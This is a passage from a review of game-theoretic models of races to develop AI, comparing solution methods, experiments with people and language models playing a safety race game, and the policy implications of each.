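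| Fictitious play, both companies starting with the same record | Both unsafe | Both safe if the record is more than 68% safe, otherwise both unsafe | Both safe if the record is more than 3% safe, otherwise both unsafe |
| Q-learning, with exploration falling slowly from a high level | Both unsafe | Both unsafe | Both safe |

These predictions are all consistent with one-shot Nash. When Nash allows two outcomes, the other methods either pick one of them or make the outcome depend on where the companies start. So the choice of method matters here only for selecting between the two equilibria.

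### Two plans that react to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han add two plans to the game, partly because many of their volunteers opened with Unsafe and then responded to what their rival did. Conditionally Safe starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts unsafe and then does the same. They estimated the payoffs of these plans by simulation, but averaging over the possible race lengths gives them exactly, apart from rounding:

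| Plan | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe | Against Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) | 118.4(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 35.2 − 14.3p |
| **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** | 110.4 − 14.4p | 68(1 − p) | 91.8 − 50.2p | 68(1 − p) |

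Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against it, Conditionally Antisocial Safe plays Unsafe once, gains half a step, and then copies its rival's Safe moves until the race ends. It always finishes ahead and takes the whole prize, so it earns 100 + 2.4 + 8 = 110.4 in an average race, before accounting for any setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han describe this win as almost risk-free. The chance of a setback is p divided by the number of rounds. This chance averages 1.3 percent at p = 0.1 and 7.9 percent at p = 0.6. At p = 0.9 it averages 12 percent, which is not negligible, but the plan still earns 97.4, compared with 59 for staying safe, and it would earn 96 even at p = 1.

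Conditionally Safe is harder to exploit. It responds to the opening Unsafe move one round late, when its rival has gone back to Safe, and the two then alternate playing Unsafe. They tie if the race lasts an even number of rounds, and the company that opened with Unsafe wins if the number is odd. Either way, that company has played Unsafe in at least half the rounds, so its setback risk is high. At p = 0.6, it still earns 61.6, a little more than the 59 it would get by being safe. At p = 0.9, it earns only 46.6, so Conditionally Safe is an equilibrium.

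| Maximum private risk p | Equilibria with two plans | Equilibria with four plans | Leading plan under imitation (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both Always Unsafe | Any pairing of Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Always Unsafe |
| 0.6 | Both Always Safe, or both Always Unsafe | Any pairing of Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
| 0.9 | Both Always Safe, or both Always Unsafe | Both Conditionally Safe | Conditionally Safe |

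The equilibria here are those in which neither player chooses at random. If each player uses either Always Unsafe or Conditionally Antisocial Safe, every move is Unsafe, so the four-plan game has unsafe equilibria at p = 0.1 and 0.6 and a safe one at p = 0.9.

The longer list of plans affects the answer more than changing the method does. At p = 0.6 it removes the safe equilibrium, because Conditionally Antisocial Safe now strictly dominates both plans that open safely. Fictitious play and the replicator equation therefore also lead to unsafe work, if Conditionally Antisocial Safe is in the starting population.

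At p = 0.9, Conditionally Safe strictly dominates Always Unsafe. Players using fictitious play, starting from an imagined record of one race with each plan, choose Conditionally Antisocial Safe once, by 39.4 to 39.2, and then always choose Conditionally Safe. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with any mix of all four plans ends up playing only Safe. The methods that disagreed about two plans now predict the same behaviour at all three risk levels.

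That agreement is partly due to the values of p that Fernández Domingos and Han happened to test. The dominance at p = 0.6 ends at about p = 0.61. Between roughly 0.65 and 0.76, mutual Always Unsafe and mutual Conditionally Safe are both equilibria, so a forecaster again needs a way to choose between them.

The safe result at p = 0.9 also depends on the rule that only winners and tied companies can suffer a setback. Against Always Unsafe, a company playing Conditionally Safe finishes half a step behind, so it avoids the risk of a setback and earns 16.6. A company that also played Always Unsafe would tie and earn 6.8 on average. If the loser's own unsafe rounds also put its payoff at risk, Conditionally Safe would earn only about 3.3 against Always Unsafe, and both companies playing Always Unsafe would be an equilibrium at p = 0.9 too.

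### Why imitation separates two plans that Nash treats alike

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the imitation process on the four plans with 100 companies, a selection intensity of 2 and a mutation rate of 1 in 100. Always Unsafe leads when p is below about 0.2, Conditionally Antisocial Safe leads from there to about 0.6, and Conditionally Safe leads above that.

Nash equilibrium can't explain the first change. Checking whether mutual unsafety is an equilibrium means comparing plans only against an unsafe rival, and there Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe earn the same. Under imitation, mutation keeps bringing in companies that follow the other two plans. Always Unsafe takes the full risk for the whole race against every rival, while Conditionally Antisocial Safe plays mostly Safe against a safe rival, so it earns slightly less in each round but runs much less risk.

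In the payoff table, the two unsafe plans earn the same at p = 0.22 against newcomers who are equally likely to be Always Safe or Conditionally Safe. This is close to the change that Fernández Domingos and Han report near 0.2. The second change reflects risk dominance. When p is above 0.63, Conditionally Safe earns more than Conditionally Antisocial Safe against a rival equally likely to follow either plan.

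Only the second change affects how safely companies behave. When Conditionally Antisocial Safe replaces Always Unsafe, the companies using it still mostly meet each other, and in those meetings they always play Unsafe.

Ties can also undermine an equilibrium. At p = 0.9, the drift towards Always Safe described earlier lets Conditionally Antisocial Safe spread. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) calls this kind of process an indirect invasion. Indirect invasion can also help safety. At p = 0.7, Conditionally Safe can't invade a population of Always Unsafe companies, but it can if more than 44 percent of them drift to Conditionally Antisocial Safe.

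### What a longer list would do

Results in other repeated games depend just as much on the list of strategies, though the effect isn't always in the same direction. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), evolution promotes defection when players have only unconditional strategies, but it can promote cooperation when they can react to the previous round and give up little enough by cooperating. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) simulates a game of ten rounds. As mutation becomes rarer, cooperation disappears with a simple list of strategies but keeps coming back with an extended one.

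The extra strategies helped cooperation in those games, but in the worked game at p = 0.6 they removed the only safe equilibrium. So we can't assume that limiting a race model to a few strategies makes its results too pessimistic.

Four plans are still very few, and García and van Veelen point out that the equilibria of a repeated game depend on which strategies the modeller allows. They report that if players may use any strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every Nash equilibrium can be destabilised by some sequence of newcomers. In their simulations of this case, the population moves between equilibria with different levels of cooperation.

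Switching to Unsafe after four Safe rounds, as described earlier, also raises a player's payoff against Conditionally Safe at p = 0.9, so the only equilibrium of the four-plan game is not an equilibrium of the full game.

The unsafe equilibrium also fails in the full game, though by much less. At p = 0.6, if both companies have been unsafe for 17 rounds and one will remain unsafe, the other does better to play one Safe round, fall behind, and keep what it has earned. Only about one race in 18 lasts that long, so the prediction of mostly unsafe play against such a rival still holds.

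### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Each volunteer played one race, for a prize worth £2. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.6, and that a general willingness to take risks would predict unsafe play. They measured this willingness by having each volunteer choose one of six gambles.

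The data supported neither prediction. Participants played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at p = 0.6 and 56.4 percent at p = 0.9, and the gambles they chose had no detectable relation to their play in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han then added the treatment with p = 0.1, where participants played Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference between treatments is barely statistically significant. But that comparison treats the two members of each pair as independent, even though they reacted to each other. In the regressions that account for this dependence and for personal characteristics, the risk level has no significant effect.

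A small gap is also hard to interpret because the three groups differed. The researchers recruited them at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the group at p = 0.1, 23 percent at p = 0.6 and 43 percent at p = 0.9. The regressions control for nationality, but other differences could remain.

The clearest pattern is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe right after their rival did. Their odds of doing so were about 2.4 times as high, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 70 percent. This fits the idea behind the two conditional plans.

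The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. In the most detailed regression, after a round in which both companies played Safe, a participant half a step behind had about 16 percent higher odds of playing Unsafe than one who was level. But after a round in which the participant played Unsafe, the estimates show that being ahead is associated with more unsafe play. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these situations shows no clear effect of position.

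Unsafe moves put a company ahead, so someone inclined to play Unsafe will often be leading, which can hide or reverse any effect of the lead itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that they found both patterns by exploring the data rather than testing a registered prediction, and that these associations don't prove cause.

### What the fitted imitation model implies

Under strong selection, the imitation model predicts a sharp drop in unsafe play that people did not show. Pham and colleagues report predictions of 99.2 percent unsafe play at p = 0.1, 98.0 percent at p = 0.6 and 1.9 percent at p = 0.9. From p = 0.6 to p = 0.9, the prediction falls by 96 percentage points, while the volunteers' unsafe share rose by less than one point.

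To bring the model closer to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han raised the mutation rate to 0.05, so companies switch plans at random five times as often as before. They found the best fit at a selection intensity of 0.01, where companies copy one another almost at random, whereas at 2 they nearly always copy the better-paid one.

This fit is weak evidence that people learn by imitation. If all four plans were equally common, half of all moves would be Unsafe whatever the value of p, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns each plan into another of the four. Weak selection and frequent mutation push the population towards that even mix. People chose Unsafe in 56 to 64 percent of moves, which is not far from half, so a model can come close to their behaviour by making payoffs matter very little.

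Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, warn against comparing the average level of cooperation in an experiment with a simulation's average unless one also compares how behaviour changes. That second comparison is impossible in this experiment because the model describes players carrying more successful plans from one race into the next, and each volunteer played only one race.

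Noisy imitation is at least realistic in other settings. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports that people were more likely to imitate a better-paid neighbour when the payoff gap was larger, but did not always do so. They also changed strategy spontaneously, even when all their neighbours had made the same choice as them. These spontaneous changes became less frequent over time but remained common.

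Inexperience could also explain why the volunteers barely responded to p. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers about the prisoner's dilemma. They estimate that when the chance of another round rises from about 10 to 90 percent, cooperation in the opening round rises only from 49 to 62 percent in people's first match, but from 20 to 81 percent by their fifteenth.

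Volunteers who had played fifteen races might therefore respond much more strongly to the risk level, though they would not necessarily become safer. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation declines with experience where no equilibrium supports it. In the full race, no equilibrium keeps both companies safe throughout at p = 0.6 or 0.9, so experienced players might learn to make a late Unsafe move.

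In the same survey, cooperation is more common where an equilibrium supports it, but such an equilibrium doesn't mean that most people will cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only where cooperating is worthwhile even for a player who has considerable doubt that the other will cooperate. This is evidence against treating a safe Nash equilibrium as a forecast. It favours methods that show how much trust the equilibrium requires, as the replicator equation's tipping point does.

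### What language models did

Pham and colleagues gave the race to seven language models, each of which played against a copy of itself. They published a breakdown by risk level for five of them:

| Player or model | Unsafe at p = 0.1 | Unsafe at p = 0.6 | Unsafe at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-plan equilibria | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
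| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, but the change was much more gradual than the theory predicts. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. Each figure comes from only ten races, so small differences between them mean little.

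Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sudden switch in the theory. It played Unsafe in essentially every round at p = 0.1 and essentially none at p = 0.9. Over the first five rounds, it played Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, so if its races covered the three risk levels equally, it must also have played Safe almost every time at p = 0.6.

Safe play at p = 0.6 contradicts the result of every method applied to the four plans, but it matches the better of the two equilibria when Always Safe and Always Unsafe are the only plans available. Two copies of the same model might reach that outcome easily, since each faces a rival that tends to play as it does. The races don't show whether Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way, or how it would play against a different model.

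GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did over the first five rounds, 54 percent of the time compared with 56 percent. But its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. When the same kind of statistical model was fitted to each group's choices, that move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 percent, but it played Unsafe only 22 percent of the time.

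People also varied much more than any one language model did. Pham and colleagues grouped players' first five rounds by similarity, using an algorithm that wasn't given the players' identities, and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A simulation that represents an industry with copies of one model would therefore leave out most of the variety in how people play.

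Instructions about character had a far larger effect than risk did in most language models. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company executive's attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk attitudes predicted almost nothing about play. The descriptions act as instructions about how to play, so they can't stand in for a person's attitude to risk.

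Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16 percent with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so Pham and colleagues don't attribute these differences to the number of rivals.

### Whether the models understood the game

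Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, using 685 answers to questions about the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
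| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B could therefore repeat the rules almost perfectly while failing to track who was ahead and what a plan was worth. A player needs to know both to find an equilibrium. When the question included a correct calculation, overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent.

The next test changed the game's presentation but not its rules. Adding a card showing the consequences of each move for the current round raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe share from 52 to 61 percent, although with 30 races in each condition the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Only 3 percent of first moves differed. Most of the change appeared later in the race, after early differences had altered the situations the model faced.

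Another test used eight different stories to describe the same game. Qwen2.5-7B never played Unsafe at any risk level when the story was about technology, but it did so up to about a third of the time with other stories.

The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories produced different play from an abstract version of the game when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. A player who understood the payoffs would have no reason to treat the two codes differently. In the accompanying check, the model correctly updated the state of the race only 12.5 percent of the time.

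These failures come from one small model and may not carry over to the seven models that played the race game. But Pham and colleagues did not run the same comprehension check on those seven, so a model that departed from every predicted equilibrium might have been responding to the wording or miscalculating its payoffs. Its play is therefore weak evidence for or against any solution method.

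## Whether more rivals, more information or more risk make a race more dangerous

Published models contradict three general lessons that people often draw from race models: that more rivals make a race more dangerous, that better information about rivals does too, and that a large enough catastrophe makes developers hold back. Most of the contradictions come from the rules of the games rather than the method used to solve them, since models solved by the same method give opposite results when their rules differ. The main exception concerns information about what rivals are doing, because some methods give the players no way to use it.

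### More rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes doom, a catastrophe that harms every firm. Fudenberg and Koh class this model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, as a static game, in which each firm decides only once.

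Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues first keep the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm then moves some of its share from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though their expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

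Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers doom risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it when the number is above.

A small example reproduces this pattern, using illustrative rules and numbers that are not taken from the paper. A firm gains 100 if it wins with a safe AGI, and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. The chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A firm's chance of finishing in any short period is proportional to the amount it spends on speed, and if all firms spent all their resources on speed, the industry would produce AGI at a rate of 0.6 a year. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year and choose once what share to spend on speed. The table shows the Nash equilibrium in which all firms choose the same share.

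| Firms | Chance of doom | Expected years until AGI | Value to each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of doom if every firm has four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9% | 7.6 | +17 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 5.9 | −16 | 29.0% |

With six firms in the race, each loses 16 on average when AGI arrives. But a firm that withdrew would still face roughly a 28 percent chance of losing 100, and would give up its one-in-six chance of the prize.

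The effect of extra resources changes sign because a breakthrough ends the race, so a firm that speeds up gives up its expected payoff from continuing. With two firms, that payoff is positive. Extra resources make it larger and bring it sooner, so the firms take more care. With six firms, the expected payoff is a loss, and extra resources bring it sooner, so each firm is keener to end the race by winning.

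In this example, the critical size is two plus the ratio of the prize to the harm from doom. It is three here, and it falls towards two as doom gets worse. If doom is much worse for a firm than winning is good, all the firms expect to lose even in a three-firm race.

Other methods mostly support the conclusion that more rivals add to the danger. In Han and colleagues' race model, mutual safety becomes a Nash equilibrium once the risk is high enough, and imitation favours safety only at a still higher risk. Both thresholds rise with the number of teams. LaCroix and Mohseni also find that larger groups cooperate less, though their model does not include a race.

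More labs also make safety harder to sustain when the race is repeated. Suppose N labs split a prize equally in every round as long as all of them are safe. A lab that cheats takes the whole prize once, and competition then eliminates everyone's profit. Staying safe is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 50 percent for two labs and 80 percent for five. Similarly, in the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners kept prices above the competitive level, but by a smaller margin as the number of firms rose from two to four. Fudenberg and Koh's models both have exactly two firms, so they don't show the effect of adding rivals.

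The exceptions come from the rules of the game. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The effect of adding a lab also depends on what it brings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, while each new lab in Gan's model adds its own computing power. If each lab's work also carries a fixed hazard, Gan finds that labs may slow down as more join, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

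### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, but in their model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race, and each one's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state 1 wins is

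1/(1 + exp(−m(performance of state 1 − performance of state 2))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10, and almost 100 percent when m is 100. The other rules follow Armstrong and colleagues, whose model is the limit as m goes to infinity. Both papers also use the same method, looking for Nash equilibria, or Bayesian Nash equilibria when capabilities are private.

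Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states are never safer when each learns its own capability than when neither knows anything. Whether making both capabilities public improves safety depends on decisiveness, m. In their main plotted example, where the maximum capability μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

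When information is public, the chance of disaster depends on how far apart the states are in capability. Suppose m = 6 and enmity is 0.9. If the states discover they are exactly level, then under Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), or 0.37, so the chance of disaster is 63 percent. If one state discovers it is ahead by a full point of capability, it can choose complete safety and still win about 85 percent of the time. The weaker state chooses a safety level of about 0.3, but it seldom wins, so the chance of disaster is only about 10 percent.

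Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer. Safety in close races also rises sharply as luck becomes more important. If m falls from 6 to 3, which gives luck a larger role, two evenly matched states raise their safety from 0.37 to 0.74, and when m is below about 2.2 they take every precaution. Under private information, a weak state can't tell whether its rival is also weak, so it cuts its safety in either case and restores less of it as luck becomes more important.

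Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous mainly in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a small lead matters more as a technology race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear how much extra effort would help. By 1942, scientists had narrowed the range enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. If AI development follows the same course, disclosing capabilities would be safest early on.

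Their other historical cases give the theory weak support at best. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and found out in 1961 that it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information and a large gap. But Khrushchev's boast had misled the Americans about who was ahead, while the states in the model hold correct probabilities about each other. The paper also gives only one case for each combination of information and gap, which is too few to test the theory.

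In the model, the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as when both states run dangerous tests. The danger rises because part of the benefit of a state's precautions then goes to its rival. With enmity at 0.9 and both states contributing equally to the risk, states that know nothing about capabilities choose safety levels up to 45 percent lower than when only the winner's precautions matter.

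### What rivals can see each other do

Even when capabilities are public in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its safety level without seeing the other's choice and can't respond afterwards. A state may therefore know that its rival has a strong research team without knowing that the rival cancelled its safety tests last week. Information about safety choices can deter carelessness, but only if someone can react to it.

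The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of subgame-perfect equilibrium shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that a lab using a grim trigger finds out only after L rounds that its rival has started going fast. The cheater gets 5 a round for L rounds and 1 afterwards, instead of 3 throughout. Staying safe is at least as good if

δ^L ≥ 1/2,

where δ is the chance of another round. Discovery after one round gives the earlier threshold of 0.5. If discovery takes five rounds, δ has to be at least 0.87. If the rival never finds out, no value of δ below 1 is enough.

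Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden development has the same basis, since pacing survives at intermediate hazards only if rivals discover a secret sprint soon enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because states can make their behaviour depend on each other's. They cite *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), which models a pact in which a state that is behind gives up one kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can enforce itself because each side has a reason to keep to it as long as the other does.

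In a race that unfolds over time, information about rivals' capabilities overlaps with information about their conduct. A firm's capability in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the sum of its past speeds, so repeated measurements of a rival's capability show whether it was fast early on or sped up recently, which a single measurement can't. An evaluator who regularly publishes labs' internal capabilities would therefore also reveal their conduct.

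Better information about rivals can still make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms barely trust each other, faster news about who has stopped can remove the only equilibrium in which they stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the financial economist David Tan, reliable monitoring calms a race while the rival is far from finishing, but a lab that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. This matches Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public information is most dangerous in close races.

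The solution method determines whether players can use what they see. In a one-shot Nash equilibrium, players choose before they can observe each other's moves. A Q-learner with only one estimate for Safe and one for Unsafe cannot record its rival's last move, so showing it that move changes nothing. Accordingly, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms earned little more than the one-shot Nash profit when they had no memory.

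A company using fictitious play keeps a record of its rival's conduct but uses it only to predict the rival's next move, so it never plays Unsafe to punish the rival or Safe to encourage it. Imitators can benefit from seeing conduct only if the modeller includes a plan that reacts to it, such as Conditionally Safe. A simulation with memoryless learners would therefore show no benefit from monitoring, whatever the payoffs, and that result would be an artifact of the method.

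### A larger catastrophe

Tan's paper, which first appeared in December 2025 and which he revised in May 2026, argues that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the system is aligned (it does what its developers intend) with probability π. An aligned system is worth V, of which the player that did not deploy gets a share S. A misaligned one costs each player D. The payoffs are:

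- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

The leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and this threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the region between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

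Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. A player would rather lead than follow once V is above 12.5. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 37.5. At V = 30, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20. If D is 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the suicide region is ten times as wide.

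This result concerns the size of the catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe does affect the decision, because a misaligned system is also worth nothing to the winner. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold doubles to 25.

The prospect of a larger catastrophe can speed up the race if a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If a player thinks that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent, leading reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × D, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. When D is 100, this reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy however small the prize. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, and it is strongest for the players who worry most about catastrophe.

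### Why other models find that risk deters

Fudenberg and Koh conclude the opposite, that a higher hazard favours pacing. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a larger loss from catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. All of these authors study forward-looking players in equilibrium, so the broad method does not explain the disagreement.

The most important difference is what happens if a player waits. Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither player deploys. Suppose that both then get 0 and that, if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. With V = 30 and D = 100, the payoffs are:

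| | B waits | B tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −6 |
| **A tries to deploy** | −6, −20 | −13, −13 |

This is a stag hunt. A player should wait if it thinks there is more than a 54 percent chance that its rival will wait too. If D rises to 1,000, the required chance falls to about 4 percent. So the payoffs that produce Tan's suicide region also make restraint much easier to sustain as the catastrophe grows, provided both players are able to wait.

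In reply to the RAND model, Tan says they can't. Abraham and colleagues describe players deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default.

Backward induction gives this some support. If both players know that V will soon pass 37.5, they know that each would then gain by deploying even if the other waits. Each therefore wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes the incentive to deploy back to lower and lower values of V, down to 12.5. But the size of the catastrophe can still matter. When D is 1,000, this reasoning starts from a value of 262.5. If AGI never becomes worth that much, no player ever gains by deploying against a rival that waits, and mutual waiting can last.

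The models also differ in who bears the loss. In the worked game, a setback harms only the company that causes it, and a high enough risk makes safety the dominant plan. Tan gets a similar effect by adding a private penalty for the player that deploys a misaligned system. In the example with D = 100, a penalty of 100 raises the lower threshold from 12.5 to 37.5.

A shared loss can still deter actors if their own restraint makes disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, but a leading firm can reduce the hazard by slowing down. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a disaster harms both states equally, but each state can make its own system safer. The firm and the states therefore have more reason for restraint when a disaster would be worse, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that expected safety rises, or at least does not fall, as the average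 harm from a disaster increases. In Tan's model, by contrast, the catastrophe cancels out because the danger is the same whoever deploys.

A winner-take-all prize strengthens Tan's result, because a player that waits gets nothing even if all goes well. If the follower received 40 percent of the prize, the lower threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the value at which the two players' combined gains cover their combined losses. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits throughout, even when they fall behind, so they lose less by slowing down.

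Deployment is also irreversible in Tan's model, where the first deployment ends the game. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lets firms withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. Each of its two firms can deploy in the first of two periods, or run tests and decide in the second. An early deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and the rival learns about its own system too, because the two are likely to share the same flaws. A firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market, but it pays for part of the harm if its system is unsafe.

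Choi and colleagues compare what competing firms do with what would maximise their joint profits. When the chance that a system is unsafe is low, competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which firms deploy too early. At higher risk, too few deploy early, because each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe. At still higher risk, neither deploys early, which would also maximise their joint profits.

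The second stage could not occur in Tan's game, where a player learns nothing useful from its rival's catastrophe. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm can benefit from watching a rival fail because it survives the failure. Their model suits faults that a company can detect and undo, such as an unreliable product, better than a loss of control that nobody can reverse. Tan's model suits such a loss of control, but only if the rival is about to deploy anyway.

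### The conclusions compared

| Conclusion | Methods under which it has been shown | What overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| More rivals make a race more dangerous | One-shot Nash; repeated-game equilibrium in the simple example above; imitation in finite populations; Q-learning in pricing games, by analogy | Private capabilities in a race where skill matters a great deal |
| More resources for every firm make AGI more dangerous | One-shot Nash, when firms are many | A number of firms below Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical market size |
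| Making capabilities public adds to the danger | One-shot Nash | More luck in who wins, or a large gap between the rivals |
| Observing rivals' conduct reduces the danger | Nash equilibrium with delayed observation; subgame-perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium | Players that decide only once or have no memory; very low trust; news that arrives too late |
| A larger catastrophe does not deter a race | Equilibrium of a pre-emption game | A rival that may also wait; private liability; a shared prize; precautions that reduce the player's own contribution to the risk |
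| Higher risk favours restraint | One-shot Nash; subgame-perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium; replicator dynamics and imitation | A rival about to deploy irreversibly, for a winner-take-all prize, with a loss that falls on everyone whoever deploys |

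## Whether policy advice depends on the method

A policy can make a race safer only by changing whatever keeps companies from working safely, and the solution method affects what that obstacle appears to be. If unsafe work is a dominant strategy, companies cut corners whatever they expect of each other, so only a change in payoffs will help. If mutual safety is an equilibrium that companies fail to reach, they need a reason to expect safe work from one another, and a believable public statement might be enough. If companies can respond to each other during the race, the outcome depends on how soon they notice a rival speeding up and whether they would actually react. If they copy whoever is doing well, a few early examples or luck can change the outcome.

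At p = 0.6 in the worked game, mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium, but imitation in a large population selects unsafe work. The two methods disagree in the same way about the close race in *To regulate or not* for risks between 0.667 and 0.778. Someone who trusts the Nash analysis might advise the companies to make a joint promise to work safely. Someone who trusts the imitation model would ask for a penalty instead, because imitators form no expectations and a promise wouldn't affect them. The table shows how large an expected charge on Always Unsafe would have to be, in the same units as the prize of 100.

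| What the charge should achieve | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual safety is an equilibrium | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation in a large population favours safety | 24.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Safety is dominant | 35.4 | 21.8 | 1.4 |

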